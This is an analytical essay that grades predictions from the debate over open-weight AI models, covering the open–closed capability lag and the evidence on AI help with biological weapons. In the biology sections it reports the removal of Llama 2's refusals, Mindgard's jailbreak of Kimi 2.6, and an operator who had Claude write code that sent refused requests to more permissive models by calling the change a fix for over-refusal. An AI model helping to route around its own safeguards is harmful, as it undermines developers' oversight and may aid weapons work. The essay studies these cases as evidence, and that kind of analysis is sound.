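Among advocates of openness, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the forecast that is easiest to check, because he specified a product, a rank and a year. In "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published in July 2024 alongside Llama 3.1, he described Llama as competitive with the most advanced models and ahead in some areas. He expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025. He based this on the history of Linux, a free operating system that began behind closed rivals and overtook them as more developers improved it. The prediction failed, as the next section explains.

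Zuckerberg also predicted that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives. He thought scrutiny would reduce accidental harm. He expected governments and large institutions to defend against deliberate misuse, because they would have models similar to those criminals used and far more computing power. He argued that closing models would not keep them from China, since spies could steal the weights, and would mainly put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. Aschenbrenner also worried about spies stealing the weights, but he wanted companies to improve their security.

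A year later, writing about the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Zuckerberg said Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that open models are safer, though it doesn't show that releasing Llama was unsafe. If open models were always safer, the danger of superintelligence would be a reason to release more of them.

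### What each group wanted, and what it stood to gain

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay in early June 2023 (Shin, 2023) that was partly libertarian. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted no barriers to open-source AI and didn't want the government to protect a "cartel" of big companies because of claims about risk that he considered incorrect. Dan Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, predicted that without downloadable models, people would be left with ones that "parrot official talking points". For libertarians, freedom to use a model is valuable in itself, so evidence about prices or security would not settle whether models should be open.

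Andreessen also wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). But anyone can download an open model, including a Chinese laboratory, so his demand for unrestricted release is in tension with his goal of keeping the West ahead of China. In the essay, which his firm a16z hosts, he also predicted that productivity growth "will accelerate dramatically" and that the arts would enter a golden age. These predictions were about AI in general, so even if they come true, they won't show that open weights were responsible.

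Sernau and Zuckerberg argued for openness as a way to win commercially. The academics and non-profit organisations mostly wanted independent research and less dependence on a few companies. Mark Surman of Mozilla told the US Senate that restrictive licensing would make a few dominant companies "AI's gatekeepers".

All of these advocates stood to gain from openness, just as Anthropic and OpenAI gain from selling access to closed models. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, many of which benefit from cheap models. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving Llama away cost it few sales and made it harder for rivals to charge for their models. LeCun said there was "really no commercial downside" to sharing, and Sernau called Meta the "one clear winner" of the Llama leak because volunteers were improving its technology for free. Academics get models they could not afford to train. Mozilla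 had started its own AI company.

Some critics of big technology companies doubted that openness would spread power. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Knight (2023) that companies had used "open" technologies to "entrench and expand centralized power". Training a model takes computing power, data and labour that few organisations can afford, so someone who downloads the weights still depends on a large company to produce the next version. Sernau's remark about Meta supports her argument, although he meant it as advice.

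### The letter of July 2026

The letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" responded to fears of a ban on Chinese models. On 20 July 2026 Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly tried to restrict them. Officials had considered putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. According to a summary of the report in PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, colleagues worried about innovation had blocked every attempt, but the rise of Kimi and the departure of a sympathetic White House adviser had made restrictions more likely.

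Fortune (2026) described Nvidia and Microsoft as the leaders of the coalition that published the letter four days later. The copy hosted by Nvidia lists 25 organisations, including Meta, Mistral, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz. PPC Land counted 77, including Google and OpenAI, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported more than 270 by 3 August. Many signatories build products on other companies' models. One of them, the coding company Replit, would face higher costs if cheap models disappeared. Its head of AI told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

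Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can't always tell when such a model has failed. Its signatories expect competition among developers, cloud providers and chip makers to lower costs and spread the benefits. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control a model after release or easily trace altered versions. The paper defends distillation as a normal technique and calls for governments to deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules.

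The letter is more cautious than the claims of 2023 and 2024.

| Earlier claim | In the letter? | What the signatories wrote in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access helps defenders | Yes | Defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" |
| Closed control concentrates power | Yes, in milder terms | It leaves technology "in the hands of a few providers"; they don't mention violence or the collapse of society |
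| Scrutiny makes AI safer | Yes, with a hedge | Safety "may depend" on letting more people test models |
| Models will spread whatever governments do | Only a trace | Restrictions could "drive innovation overseas" |
| Open models will overtake closed ones | No | Customers can keep the largest models for "genuine frontier problems" |
| People won't pay for restricted models | No | Open models save customers from paying top prices "for every task" |
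| There is plenty of time | No | They say nothing about how fast AI will advance |
| China's dominance is the greatest risk | Only indirectly | They call for American leadership without naming China |

The claims that open models would win disappeared. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter, he wrote that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier, which Sernau would not have said in 2023. The signatories could drop those earlier claims without weakening their case against a ban, because an open model can be useful without being the best.

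Most of the remaining statements describe the present or what "can" happen, so they are hard to grade. The claim that competition drives down costs implies a prediction about prices, and the claim about defence implies that open models will help people find and fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Amodei disputes the second prediction, which researchers can test. The warning that "premature restrictions" would stifle competition or push innovation abroad can be graded only if a government imposes such restrictions. The signatories gave no dates for any of these predictions.

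## Whether open models would keep up with closed ones

Unlike the 2026 letter, several forecasts from 2023 and 2024 specified whether open or closed models would lead, and they contradicted each other. Sernau expected open models to overtake OpenAI's, Zuckerberg expected Llama to lead the industry from 2025, and Aschenbrenner expected open models to fall behind.

Most other predictions in the debate depend on the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Amodei's forecast about biological weapons, for example, covered the strongest models from July 2025 to July 2026. Open models would match them between November 2025 and November 2026 if the lag were four months, but no earlier than July 2027 if it were two years.

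The lag also determines how much competition open models provide. A company can charge a high price for a closed model only while free ones can't do the same work, so advocates of openness hope for a short lag, which advocates of restriction fear. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy assume a few companies control the strongest models, and that an open model of similar strength would completely change this.

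### Two ways to measure the gap

One way to measure the gap between open and closed models is to subtract the best open model's score from the best closed model's score on a given date. Another is to measure how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does both with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. GPT-4 scored about 126 on the index in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

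The gap in scores depends on both the lag in time and the speed of progress. The best closed score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a four-month lag equals a gap of about 5 points (15 × 4/12). If progress doubled to 30 points a year, the same lag would equal a gap of 10 points. A growing gap in scores therefore doesn't always mean that open developers are taking longer to catch up.

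Epoch AI's figures for January to May 2026 don't seem to fit this calculation. It found an average lag of four months but an average gap of 8 points, which would take more than six months to close at 15 points a year. The lag is shorter because of how Epoch handles uncertainty. It recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months, which fits the 8-point gap much better.

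The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind closed models when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no stronger open model had come out in those 29 days.

The gap between open and closed models can sound very different depending on whether it is measured in time or in test scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model in June scored 60.

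### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2, released about 14 months after GPT-4, as the model that caught up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* likewise found that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took over a year to match GPT-4 on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The lag then shrank quickly. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka, using a different index, puts the model 71 days behind at release.

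OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the o1 models. DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025, and Raschka puts its lag behind o1 at 130 days. A summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

R1 showed that a Chinese company could reproduce a major American advance in about four months and let anyone download the result. But R1 was much better at answering exam questions than at doing a job. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration, but tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) suggest a possible reason for the claim. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, R1 scored 87.5 percent and Claude Opus 4,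 which Anthropic released four months later, scored 90.2. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software, R1 solved 25.4 percent of the tasks and Opus 4 solved 66.7.

OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with models weaker than its best closed model. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 141 on Epoch AI's index, while the closed GPT-5, released two days later, scored 150. Alibaba's open Qwen3 had scored about 146 in July. The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* places gpt-oss "a tier below the frontier".

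Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and described the lag as about three months. It called the four-month lag it measured in early 2026 slightly larger. The two figures are poor evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days.

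Kimi K3 was a bigger step than R1 because people could give it real work. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later, according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues judged that it and GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had made Anthropic rich. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model came second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a private test where models produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office work from thousands of files.

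Moonshot itself said that Kimi K3 still trailed those two closed models overall, and Raschka puts it 95 days behind at release. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent on a test of cyberattack skills, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

The closed models' lead kept changing size that autumn. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of only five points on Epoch's index on 1 September and noted that the gap resets with every release cycle. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days later. By 3 December, Fable 5.2 led the index Raschka used with 368, and K3.1 Pro was the best open model with 337. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had come out on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

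Users' votes show a smaller difference in quality but a longer lag. On Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, closed models took the top ten places in the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Kimi K3 was 22nd with a rating of 1488, against 1527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the standard formula for such ratings, users would pick Gemini over K3 about 56 percent of the time. But K3 ranked below Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

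The lag could grow even if Chinese laboratories keep improving, because they may stop publishing the weights of their best models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new flagship models from that month, all closed, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag between open and closed models depends most on the choice of benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the lag narrowed over the year and a half to January 2025, but the trend after that depended on the test. The lag was four months on Artificial Analysis's index and up to eight months on the tasks of METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks that models can complete.

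| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict count |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (UK AI Security Institute) | Models up to October 2025 | 4 months |
| METR's tasks (UK AI Security Institute) | Models up to October 2025 | Up to 8 months |
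| METR's tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

On cyber tasks, the most recent estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI fall between four and seven months.

The UK AI Security Institute suggested two explanations for its results. Developers who are behind may tune their models more heavily to popular benchmarks, or open models may have more trouble with long tasks. CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, are consistent with both. The model scored 89.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 89.8 percent for GPT-5, and beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test. But it solved only 56.2 percent of the software tasks, while GPT-5 solved 63.0 percent.

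Mozilla's later figure is more favourable to open models. Mozilla estimates that the length of task models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At the closed rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and two fitted trends are a weak basis for such a forecast.

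Developers can train a model on tasks similar to those in public benchmarks, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimates of their lag may be too short. Clark found K3 brittle, so he suspected that Moonshot had tuned it in this way. But tuning can't fully explain K3's scores, because Artificial Analysis's office test was private. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index in November so that developers can't train on most of it. Fable 5.2, a closed model, soon led the index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

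Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, may also affect the estimates. A developer can train an open model to imitate a closed model's answers without working out how to produce them, but only once the closed model is available. This would keep the open model close behind the closed one without putting it ahead. The open model might also do well on the kinds of question its developer collected and worse on others, so different benchmarks would give different lags. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the catching up comes from distillation, which has become a subject of dispute between the United States and China.

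Cost also complicates the comparison between open and closed models. Kimi K3's price per unit of text was about half that of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 聯合新聞網's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*. But on the office test, Artificial Analysis found that K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, and the machines needed to run it cost millions to tens of millions of yen, or roughly tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

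A company that can afford the machines to run large open models is only a few months behind the frontier, but someone with a single graphics card has to wait for smaller models to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. This longer lag is more relevant to predictions about criminals working alone at home, although they could also rent access to a large open model from a hosting company.

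All of these estimates compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the best existing models than the estimates suggest.

### How the forecasts turned out

Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fall dramatically behind is **not borne out**. When he published it in June 2024, open developers had just taken 14 months to match GPT-4. When his forecast window closed in June 2026, they were about four months behind, or six on the strict count. The best evidence for his forecast is that Llama 3.1 405B caught up with closed models a few weeks after his essay, so the lag did grow after that. But it grew by only a few months, far less than he predicted.

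LeCun's opposite claim, that companies doing AI research in secret fall behind, is also **not borne out**. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept much of their research secret, and their models have stayed ahead.

Sernau's memo predicted that open-source alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI. This is **untested** because he gave no deadline. Results so far don't support it either, since open models have beaten OpenAI's only on particular tests. He also advised that Google should not expect to catch up. The forecast behind that advice is **not borne out**, because Google's closed Gemini models held the top three places on Arena in November 2026.

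Sernau also predicted that people wouldn't pay for restricted models once free ones were comparable. Judging by its rating, Kimi K3 would win about 44 percent of comparisons with the best closed model, not far below the 48.3 percent against ChatGPT that had impressed him. Yet Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. The prediction is **not borne out**, although K3 is free only to people who already have the hardware.

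Sernau was partly right about why a lead would be hard to defend. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, and K2.5 scored only about two points lower. Matching GPT-5 five months later therefore took much less computation than building it first. But well-funded laboratories did this by training very large models, whereas Sernau had volunteers in mind.

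Zuckerberg's prediction that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025 has **not come true**. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133.5 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data. OpenAI's o1, released the previous December, scored 140.6. A version of DeepSeek-V3 released in March scored 136.2, so Llama wasn't the best open model either. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed.

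### What each argument needed

The best models have stayed closed, apart from Llama's brief tie in 2024, but this does little to support Aschenbrenner because it was already true when he wrote. His case for guarding algorithms and weights much more closely depended on secrecy giving American companies a lasting lead. If rivals catch up in four to six months anyway, better security protects a lead of only that length. It might still be worthwhile if AI begins to improve so fast that a few months decide who is ahead for good, but nobody has tested that yet.

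Sernau's advice that Google give up on restricted models also made sense only if free models caught up and stayed level, because a company whose models are always a few months ahead can keep selling that advantage.

Zuckerberg's case for open release depended less on his failed forecast than Sernau's did. Developers could adapt Llama and researchers could inspect it even if it wasn't the best model in the world. Zuckerberg also argued that large institutions could defend themselves with more computing power, and that argument required only that their models be about as good as the attackers'.

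Advocates of restriction can accept that closed models lead, because their warnings depend on how soon open models follow. If the general lag also applies to dangerous abilities, a government that sees one in a closed model has roughly four to eight months before it appears in a model anyone can download. That is probably too little time to pass a law, though it is enough to fix some software.

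## Biological weapons

Many of the most serious predictions about open models concern disease. A few months' warning probably helps least in biology because, as Amodei argued, vaccines take years.

For these predictions to come true, open models must contain the knowledge needed to make a weapon, that knowledge must help untrained people, someone who wants to cause mass death must use it, and an attack must follow. Each condition can be met without the next, and there is less evidence about the later ones.

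### The first tests

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that releasing the weights of more capable future models, "no matter how robustly safeguarded", would spread the ability to acquire "pandemic agents and other biological weapons". Several of them, including the biologist Kevin Esvelt, worked at MIT and at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

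Their evidence came from an exercise at MIT. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, pretended to be bioterrorists and spent one to three hours asking two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. One was Meta's own version, which refused dangerous requests. Developers had trained the other, nicknamed "Spicy", not to refuse. The organisers chose the 1918 virus because most people now have some immunity to related strains, so it probably wouldn't spread.

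The organisers told participants to make their bad intentions obvious, because Llama 2's safeguards caught blatant requests but not well-disguised ones. This let the organisers use Llama 2 as a stand-in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and see what changed when someone removed them. Meta's version almost always refused. Spicy, the version without safeguards, nearly always tried to help, but it also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. Nobody got all the information they needed, but one person came very close.

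Removing the refusals cost about $200, while Gopal and colleagues estimated that training a model like Llama 2 costs $3 million to $6 million. They spent about $20 more training Spicy, the model with its refusals removed, on virology papers, but this extra training made no noticeable difference.

The experiment was good evidence that anyone could strip a model's safeguards cheaply, but poor evidence that the model gave participants information they could not have found without it. *Propaganda or Science*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the experiment had no control group. A third group with only a search engine would have shown how much the model added. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that websites and scientific papers held enough information for someone with the right skills. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that "much, if not all" of what language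 models reveal is available to anyone better than average at searching the internet.

The objection weakens claims about Llama 2 more than it weakens the forecast, which was about later models. But Gopal and colleagues extrapolated from everything participants learned, when they needed to know how much of it came from the model.

In a 2024 study, the research organisation RAND compared teams that planned a biological attack using only the internet with teams that also had a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were.

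### What open models know

Models have improved a great deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute tests them on open-ended biology questions on which people with PhDs score 38 percent. It found that models first beat these experts in early 2024, and that by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical virology problems, and leading models now outperform experts on several biology benchmarks of this kind.

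Open models were close behind closed ones. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous the model might become if someone tampered with it. Zhang (2026) reports some of the results in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. On questions about troubleshooting and the practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model from OpenAI. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

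If people could already download Chinese models with similar scores, R1 and Kimi K2, then gpt-oss can't have added much marginal risk on this test. According to Zhang, OpenAI concluded that releasing it could still add new capabilities. Marginal risk again depends on the baseline, though, because all three models were a large step up from Llama 2.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may spread this knowledge further. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers are about biology. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic based this on its own unpublished research and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so other researchers should check it.

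Biological design tools, the AI systems that scientists use to predict or design molecules such as proteins, also matter here. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, most of them are open source and have no guardrails. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to put their questions to AI agents, which will run several of these tools and explain the results in plain language. An open language model could then help someone with tasks that the model couldn't do on its own.

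The first link is **borne out** for the kind of knowledge that a written test can measure. Open models may still not know everything a weapon requires. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, even the best models of 2025 struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish, though they could find the parts for it. Answers that sound dangerous may also be wrong. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got the open model Kimi 2.6 to offer help with bioweapons, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* doesn't mention any check of whether the model's answers were accurate.

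### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Someone can know how a laboratory method works and still be unable to carry it out. Most public studies with human participants, including RAND's, tested only planning or finding information, and the few that tested laboratory work were short or had at most ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

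Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and, from August, GPT-5. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to a group. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which equipment and materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

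The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a type of virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main question, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was how many people would complete a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
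| Core sequence: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence: result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells: result | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells: result among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the other group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain. Almost everyone, including the experts, had expected the work to be easier and AI to help more. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often, and about six days sooner, but the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. That comparison is less reliable, because the people who keep attending may differ between the groups.

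Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success, but they put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5 percent. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it after seeing how few people had finished. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in tasks 2 to 5.

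Part of the reason AI didn't help more is that it was often wrong, including when participants had to choose DNA fragments and materials. The AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how skilled people do the work. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

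Slides on the California State Assembly's website suggest two reasons why AI has been of limited help to people trying to misuse it: models make too many errors, and people are not yet skilled at getting the relevant information from them. The trial fits the first explanation well. The evidence for the second is mixed, since participants who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

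### What the trial can't settle

Openness advocates can fairly cite this trial against the claim that the AI of 2025 let beginners make viruses. But the trial does not show that AI gave them no help, because it was too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, and a 73 percent chance if it had tripled them.

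The models tested in the trial are also out of date. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 did not exist when it ended, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. Later models may make fewer of the errors that hindered participants, and people may have become better at using AI models.

Even a large benefit would not have shown that a beginner can make a weapon. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, split the process into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and make each stage work with the next, without anyone checking the results.

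The trial used closed models, but it is useful evidence about open ones. Its models ran without the automatic filters that companies add to catch dangerous questions, and anyone running an open model can also leave them out. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 overall, so the results are a reasonable guide to what beginners could have done with the best open models of early 2026, but not to what they could do with Kimi K3.

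AI has a clearer effect on planning. The UK AI Security Institute asked people without relevant expertise to write plans for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The corresponding increase in probability is smaller. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34 percent of the AI group would have.

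The Institute also says that in its internal studies, beginners succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' results. But the Institute had not published the details, and keen participants may both ask the AI more questions and work harder. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of 57 beginners who worked entirely on computers, so it can't settle the disagreement about laboratory work.

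The second link is **partly borne out**. AI helps beginners write plans and probably helps them get further in a laboratory, but the largest trial found no increase in the number who finished. A trial with a 2026 open model would be much more informative than another written test.

### Who has used AI for this

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believed no company had published such evidence about its own product before.

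The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does "not assert that they intended harm". Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous to people or other mammals. The other three concerned poxviruses, venoms and toxins. Much of this work could also lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic was worried partly because some scientists had links to military or state programmes, and because they had hidden their identities or locations to get access to Claude.

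The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. He then changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the operator presented the change as a fix for excessive refusals.

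The filters had more effect in the second case, where they restricted a researcher studying bird flu to some of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the help he got was mainly clerical. In the third case, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application in about an hour. The filter let it through because the proposed research aimed to weaken a virus.

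Both camps can find support in these cases. The scientists used a closed model with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and it still helped several of them, so restricting open models would not remove the danger. But Anthropic could block requests, investigate, ban accounts and warn governments because the requests passed through its systems. As CBS News pointed out, the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this when people run the model on their own machines.

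Anthropic can't see everything either. The platform in the first case also reached Claude through a service that kept no record of conversations. In a separate conventional weapons case, a researcher in China used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only Claude's part of the work. Any count of known cases will therefore make open models look safer than they are.

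The most important detail for the debate over open weights is probably that users took refused questions to more permissive models, though Anthropic doesn't say whether those models were open. If refused users can switch to an equally capable model without filters, Claude's filters barely hinder them. If the alternatives are much weaker, as they were for the bird flu researcher, the filters provide some protection. The lag between closed and open models therefore affects how much a closed developer's safeguards can protect against misuse. Anthropic concludes that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. Developers of open models cannot do this once the weights are public, so the recommendation also favours companies like Anthropic.

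These users were very different from the ones in the predictions of 2023. Hinton worried about "crazies", and Gopal and colleagues about people without laboratory training. Anthropic found trained scientists, some of them in state programmes, who already had the skills that most of Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. A trial with beginners provides little evidence of how much AI helps such scientists, who need it least but might still work considerably faster with it.

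The third link is **untested**. The people who predicted malicious use of open models set no deadline for it. Anthropic's five cases do not confirm the prediction, because Anthropic neither claims that anyone intended harm nor identifies an open model in any of them.

### Whether an attack follows

No AI-assisted biological attack has occurred on the scale these forecasts described. Anthropic wrote that its cases were evidence of state-linked researchers routinely evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats".

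The absence of a mass-casualty biological attack since 2023 is very weak evidence about whether AI has raised the risk, because such attacks were already rare. To use invented numbers, if the chance of an attack was 1 percent a year before language models and AI doubled it to 2 percent, the chance of three years without one would fall only from about 97 percent to 94 percent. The fourth link is also **untested**, because neither Gopal and colleagues nor Hinton gave a date more specific than "soon".

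### Amodei's forecast for 2025 and 2026

Amodei predicted a substantial risk that, between July 2025 and July 2026, AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" of making a biological weapon.

Between May 2025 and February 2026, leading companies became much less confident that their models were safe. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger protections against the model helping people make biological and other weapons, and described this as a precaution. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

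Being unable to rule something out is much weaker than showing that it has happened. That same month, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, companies would have to keep saying that they can't rule out serious harm even if their models still lacked several things needed to cause it.

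The more direct evidence is mixed. At the start of the window, the models in Hong and colleagues' trial still gave beginners wrong sequences and materials. In September 2026, shortly after the window closed, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence about its current models was no longer certain.

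Amodei's forecast about capability has been **partly borne out**. He was right that AI would soon supply much more of the specialised knowledge than it could in 2023, and roughly right about when companies would begin to treat this as a serious danger. But nobody has publicly shown that a model can supply all the missing pieces. He spoke of a substantial risk, so his warning was not necessarily wrong.

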